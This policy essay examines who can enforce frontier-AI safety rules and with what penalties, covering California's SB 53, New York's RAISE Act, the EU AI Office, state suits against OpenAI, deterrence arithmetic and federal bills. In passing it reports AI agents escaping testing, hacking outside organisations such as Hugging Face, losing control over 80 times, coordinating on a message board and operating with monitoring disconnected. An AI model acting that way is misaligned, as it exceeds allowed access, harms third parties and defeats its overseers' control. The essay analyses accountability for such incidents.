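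## Who should enforce the rules, and with what penalties?

A developer that never logs its exceptions, or ignores a ruling on an ambiguous rule, loses nothing unless somebody can punish it or make it stop. As of late 2026, several public bodies can do one or the other. The American ones mostly rely on laws much older than frontier AI.

### Who can act now

Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. The act does not define what counts as one violation, so a monitor that stayed off for thirty days might count as one violation or thirty. Its penalty clause provides for fines but not for taking a model off the market.

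New York's RAISE Act will work similarly from January 2027. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Yearly audits should give Illinois evidence that California's attorney general has to subpoena.

The European Commission has much broader powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information faces the same maximum fine.

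The Commission had held these enforcement powers for four months by early December, and it does not appear to have announced a formal case against a frontier developer under them. The investigation of X that it opened in January, over sexualised images made with Grok, falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

American states can also use their general consumer-protection laws. In June the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and that the suit names Sam Altman personally. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) describes a subpoena that New York's attorney general sent the same month for a coalition of states. The subpoena covers OpenAI's internal policies as well as advertising, health data and children. OpenAI told reporters it was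 cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationally, may also be investigating OpenAI and other developers, according to reports mentioned in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it, as it did with Facebook, which paid $5 billion in 2019.

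### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The state blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

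The suit does not appear to rest on SB 53. The caption cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance statute. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. That is the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law and far below the maximum under SB 53. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* also treats the suit as a case brought without an AI statute. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice.

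The older Unfair Competition Law has some advantages for the state over SB 53. SB 53 covers OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but the state accuses OpenAI of failing to run the continuous monitoring in a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, notes that the Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers models released externally and omits the promise to halt development at the Critical level. SB 53's good-faith exception also would not apply under the older law. The state need only show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it.

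The state makes four main allegations, and they are not equally easy to prove.

| Allegation | What the state would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removed protections during tests | The practice was unfair, which courts often judge by weighing the harm against the benefit | Testers need some protections off to measure hacking ability |
| OpenAI broke its internal policies | A policy required something OpenAI did not do, and this made its conduct unfair or its public statements misleading | Breaking a voluntary policy is not illegal in itself |
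| OpenAI gave misleading assurances | The public was likely to be deceived | A court may dismiss words such as "robust" as vague praise |
| OpenAI resisted subpoenas | The demands were lawful and OpenAI's answers fell short | This supports an order to hand over documents more clearly than it supports a penalty |

The third allegation looks strongest, provided the state can cite specific assurances that OpenAI gave before July. OpenAI has conceded that its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover the tests that led to the attack. If it had told the public that it constantly monitored such tests, the state would have little else to prove. The first allegation is much stronger when applied to the missing monitoring than to the classifiers, because classifiers would have spoiled the measurement.

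The nuisance claim is harder to make. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets, that affects a considerable number of people. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. They later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid maker, because it did not want nuisance law to cover dangerous products in general.

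OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed a few organisations and that the attack is over. The state answers that the danger continues, because any computer connected to the internet could be the next target. The 80 incidents support the state's argument, although the number means little until somebody establishes how serious each one was. The list might include both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a health database.

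OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Pusateri added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The company also points to the technical reports it has published, the organisations it has notified and the safeguards it has since strengthened.

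The complaint about being singled out has some truth, since even Not For Private Gain acknowledges that Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But common practice is a weak excuse. In a 1932 American negligence case, a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although most tugs had none. A prosecutor may also reasonably begin with the most serious case.

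The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state served the most recent subpoena about seven weeks before it sued, so OpenAI may argue that it needed more time. But OpenAI did give Bonta's office the figure of 80 incidents, so a legal demand can produce useful information even from a company that the state accuses of stonewalling.

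The lawsuit could reveal more. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, but only ignoring them would clearly amount to circumvention. If the case gets as far as the exchange of documents, the messages that on-call staff sent on June 27 could show which happened, though a settlement might leave them sealed.

### The letter from fifteen states

Before California responded to the attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Altman on August 3. All fifteen are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so OpenAI faces pressure from both parties.

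In their letter, the attorneys general mention possible breaches of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws but do not name a statute. Citing press reports, they write that monitoring systems had been "disconnected" in earlier tests of the models. That would be important evidence, but they do not say whether a person or a model disconnected the systems, or whether anyone at OpenAI approved it.

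They demanded that OpenAI preserve eleven categories of records, including any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing, and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. They also demanded that it stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it was able to run them responsibly.

The first demand probably matters most. A letter cannot compel OpenAI to hand anything over, but a court may penalise a company that destroys records after such a warning. For example, deleting an engineer's message asking for live monitoring in May would now be much riskier.

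The third demand goes too far if it lasts. European law requires tests of hacking ability, so OpenAI could not obey both the attorneys general and the AI Office for long. A demand for live monitoring and proven isolation would have been enough. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, which does compel an answer.

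Criminal law has played little part so far. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same attack by a foreign state would probably have violated the federal computer hacking law and led to an indictment. That law generally applies only if someone intended the unauthorised access, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI did.

### Private lawsuits

Four non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm from systems they do not fully understand, and ask a court to intervene.

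Private plaintiffs do not have to worry about elections or a state's relationship with its largest employers. They also avoid the objection that OpenAI is being singled out. But they cannot collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, and since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property themselves. In 2023 California's highest court let an association meet this test by showing that it had diverted staff time to fight the practice it was suing over, so the groups may be able to meet it too.

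Their larger difficulty is that the claim is so broad. A judge can enforce a company's promise to do monitoring, but ordering five companies to stop building a technology until they understand it would mean making national policy, which most judges would be reluctant to do.

### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

State officials also have power over OpenAI that they do not have over its rivals. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its main business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charitable assets, so they could have opposed the change. They let it proceed in return for 20 concessions.

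Not For Private Gain describes the most important requirement: when OpenAI's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board can also demand extra safeguards or stop a release.

As written, this is a stronger rule than anything in SB 53, because it covers decisions about internal tests and OpenAI cannot rewrite it alone. Whether someone has broken it depends mainly on motive. If a director wrote that OpenAI should resume the hacking tests on July 7 because a delay would cost too much, that message would be evidence of a broken promise even though nobody had breached a safety framework. Without such a message, a broken promise would be hard to prove, because a director can nearly always give a safety reason for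 moving quickly.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had resisted. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

The committee may also be unable to watch the company closely. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any staff of its own. As of September, everyone on the non-profit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring it would appoint a second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board, and after ten months it had not done so. Two directors it did appoint run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These findings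 come from critics, but most are easy to check.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the agents' escapes in May and June. The two attorneys general could ask and, if it had not, demand that OpenAI report alerts about such escapes to the committee within a day. This would put very little burden on OpenAI and make it harder for the board to claim ignorance next time. The caption of California's November suit does not cite the restructuring terms, so Bonta may be saving them for later.

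### How large would a fine have to be?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing. That is about $128,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum fine for a violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

A fine should reflect both what the developer gained and its chance of escaping punishment. If *G* is the gain, *p* the chance that an enforcer both discovers and proves the violation, and *F* the fine, breaking the rule is profitable on average whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *F*. Suppose Egret's developer gains $57 million by cutting its tests and launching early, and has a 10% chance of being caught. The fine must exceed $57 million / 0.1, or $570 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so the attorney general would have to prove more than 570 separate violations to make the early launch unprofitable.

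The table applies the same 10% chance to several maximum fines and compares them with Anthropic's revenue.

| Fine | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | $100,000 |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | $300,000 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, 80 incidents and two defendants | $400,000 | 3 minutes | $40,000 |
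| EU, 3% of a year at the third-quarter 2026 rate | $2.04 billion | 11 days | $204 million |
| EU, 3% of a year at the third-quarter 2025 rate | $168 million | 22 hours | $17 million |

The total penalty under the Unfair Competition Law depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. If it counted every misleading message that reached a Californian instead of every incident, the total could be enormous. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many deceptive communications. A large company can therefore face a larger penalty under a law with a $2,500 maximum than under one with a $1 million maximum.

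The last two rows show a weakness in the European cap, which is based on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, so a fine imposed on it in 2026 would be capped at less than a day of its current revenue. That is too little to deter Egret's developer if it were growing as fast. The cap catches up once growth slows, but basing it on turnover in the twelve months before the decision would fix most of the problem.

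This arithmetic leaves a lot out. A lawsuit also drives away customers and staff and distracts executives, and OpenAI and Anthropic have investors to reassure. Many bad safety decisions involve no calculation. The on-call staff on June 27, for example, were surely not weighing the expected fine. Larger penalties might still have changed what they did, but only if the threat had led managers to tell them to stop a test when in doubt.

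Raising the chance of detection works as well as raising the fine, and it is fairer to the few companies that get caught. If auditors and good records raised that chance from 10% to 50%, the fine needed to deter Egret's developer would fall from $570 million to $114 million. The smaller fine would be much easier for a legislature to approve and for a judge to impose.

Fines also affect whether a company reports its own breaches. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, Mowshowitz worried that the law punishes a developer for being honest. If a hidden breach has a 10% chance of being caught, hiding it costs less on average than reporting it, unless the fine for a reported breach is less than a tenth of the fine for a concealed one. Fining Egret's developer $60 million for a breach it reports and $700 million for one it hides would both deter breaches and encourage reporting. After counting what it gained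 from the breach, the company would lose $3 million if it reported it and an average of $13 million if it hid it, so it would do best to run the tests properly. Ordinary discounts for cooperation, of a third or a half, are much too small to have this effect.

### Orders to stop

An order to halt a release can hurt a rich company more than a fine. If a new model would add a tenth to Anthropic's revenue, each day of delay would cost about $18 million, and a month would cost about $550 million. The monthly figure is close to the fine that would deter Egret's developer, and a legislature doesn't have to guess the right amount in advance. Unlike a fine, the order also protects the public while the company repairs the safeguard.

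If a regulator mistakenly halts a safe model for a month, the developer loses half a billion dollars and may lose its market to a less careful rival. The power to halt a model therefore needs a short time limit, a published reason and a quick appeal. A ten-day order would give the regulator time to run its own tests, and renewing it would require a judge's approval.

Taking a model off the market would also have done nothing about the July attack, because the research model that did most of the damage had never been released. A useful order has to cover training and internal use. California is seeking an injunction that could cover both, though a judge would need help deciding which tests were safe enough to resume. In other fields, courts often appoint an independent monitor to provide this help, and the company pays for it. One of the evaluators already working inside OpenAI could advise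 such a monitor.

Executives could also be held personally liable for some statements. After the Enron scandal, Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. An AI developer's chief executive might certify each quarter that the monitoring described in the company's framework had been running, apart from listed exceptions. The duty should cover only facts that can be checked. The science of model safety is unsettled, so requiring executives to certify that a model is safe would punish them for taking the losing side in a scientific dispute.

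### The three federal proposals

A federal regulator could combine most of these powers. As of early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

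The proposals differ most over who decides that a model is safe enough. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could still block a model, but would find it harder to name a rule the developer had broken. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go beyond individual releases and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

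The SAFE AI Act also has the most ambitious approach to access, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. Such evaluators might have seen the agents' message board in May. An approval system like the MONITOR Act's could miss such a danger unless the regulator also looked at models the developer did not plan to release. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things as the company does, but rotating them every year or two would help.

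The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could then have claimed its losses from OpenAI without proving what anybody at OpenAI knew. Liability works well for moderate harms, because having to pay for the damage gives the developer a reason to prevent it. It works poorly for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites a warning in Anthropic's securities filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so liability would give the company only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage.

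Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Frontier developers released several generations of models in the 18 months before December 2026, so the bill would need to include interim powers, especially over internal testing. Under the MONITOR Act, approvals would be delayed if the regulator had too few testers, and companies would press it to approve models without careful review.

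Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill had stalled in Congress despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. A large developer can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller one out of business, and it may prefer one regulator it knows to fifty state attorneys general, though its support doesn't make a bill weak.

### Could anyone enforce an international rule?

Most international proposals have no enforcer. The Next Web reports that the Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year. Either plan could lead to useful inspections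 if governments let inspectors in.

The International Atomic Energy Agency shows the limits an international AI regulator might face. Its inspectors can visit nuclear sites and report violations to the UN Security Council, but the United States, China and three other countries can veto any punishment there. An AI regulator would have the same trouble with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most in AI, and computer code is easier to hide than a uranium plant.

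Governments with something to withhold have a better chance of enforcing the rules. The EU can deny a developer access to its market, and countries that make advanced chips can refuse to sell it any. Several countries could agree to recognise the same tests and act together against a developer that failed them. Such an agreement would cover nearly every company in this debate, but it would not bind a country with both its own chips and its own market.

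### Dividing the work

On June 27, when the alert came in, only OpenAI could have stopped the test in time. Its staff had the logs, understood the system and could act within minutes. No outside enforcer will match a company's speed or knowledge, so the power to halt a test has to start with the company. But the people who hold that power work for the company that wants the results. The Safety and Security Committee is more independent, yet it can act only on what staff tell it. OpenAI could require the on-call engineer to alert the committee without asking a manager first.

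A federal regulator is the best candidate for the next step, deciding whether a model may still be tested or released after a serious failure. The Commerce Department already has people who test frontier models, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and federal orders would apply to every developer in the country. The objection is that the regulator would lack independence, because the department also exists to promote American industry and the president can dismiss its leaders at will. Duball describes President Trump's framework for the companies as "self-regulatory". An administration that wanted faster development could tell the regulator to approve everything. Commissioners with fixed terms, whom a president could not easily dismiss, would be better able to resist that pressure, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect such officials.

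State attorneys general are slower and know less about the technology. California sued four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. They are better placed to punish deception and broken promises after the event, which requires lawyers and documents more than machine-learning researchers. Being elected makes them independent of Washington, but it also gives them a reason to seek publicity, and fifty of them could make conflicting demands, as the August letter's ban on hacking tests shows. The Trump administration has set out to challenge state AI laws in court. It would have more trouble attacking a general law against deception, because such a law applies equally to companies in every industry.

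The EU is the only outside enforcer that can already impose large fines, get technical access and withdraw a model. It may hesitate to use these powers against American companies while it negotiates trade with the US government, and it can do little about a model that a developer does not release in the EU. Its main value to Americans may be the evidence it collects. If OpenAI must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted account of a failed safeguard, the company will find it harder to give California a vaguer one.

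These enforcers' powers would overlap, and developers can fairly complain about paying several times for the same mistake. A court or regulator could reduce a penalty by what the company has already paid elsewhere for the same conduct. Congress should not remove the overlap by overriding the states. If it did, and a single federal official decided to ignore another event like that of June 27, nobody else would have the power to act.
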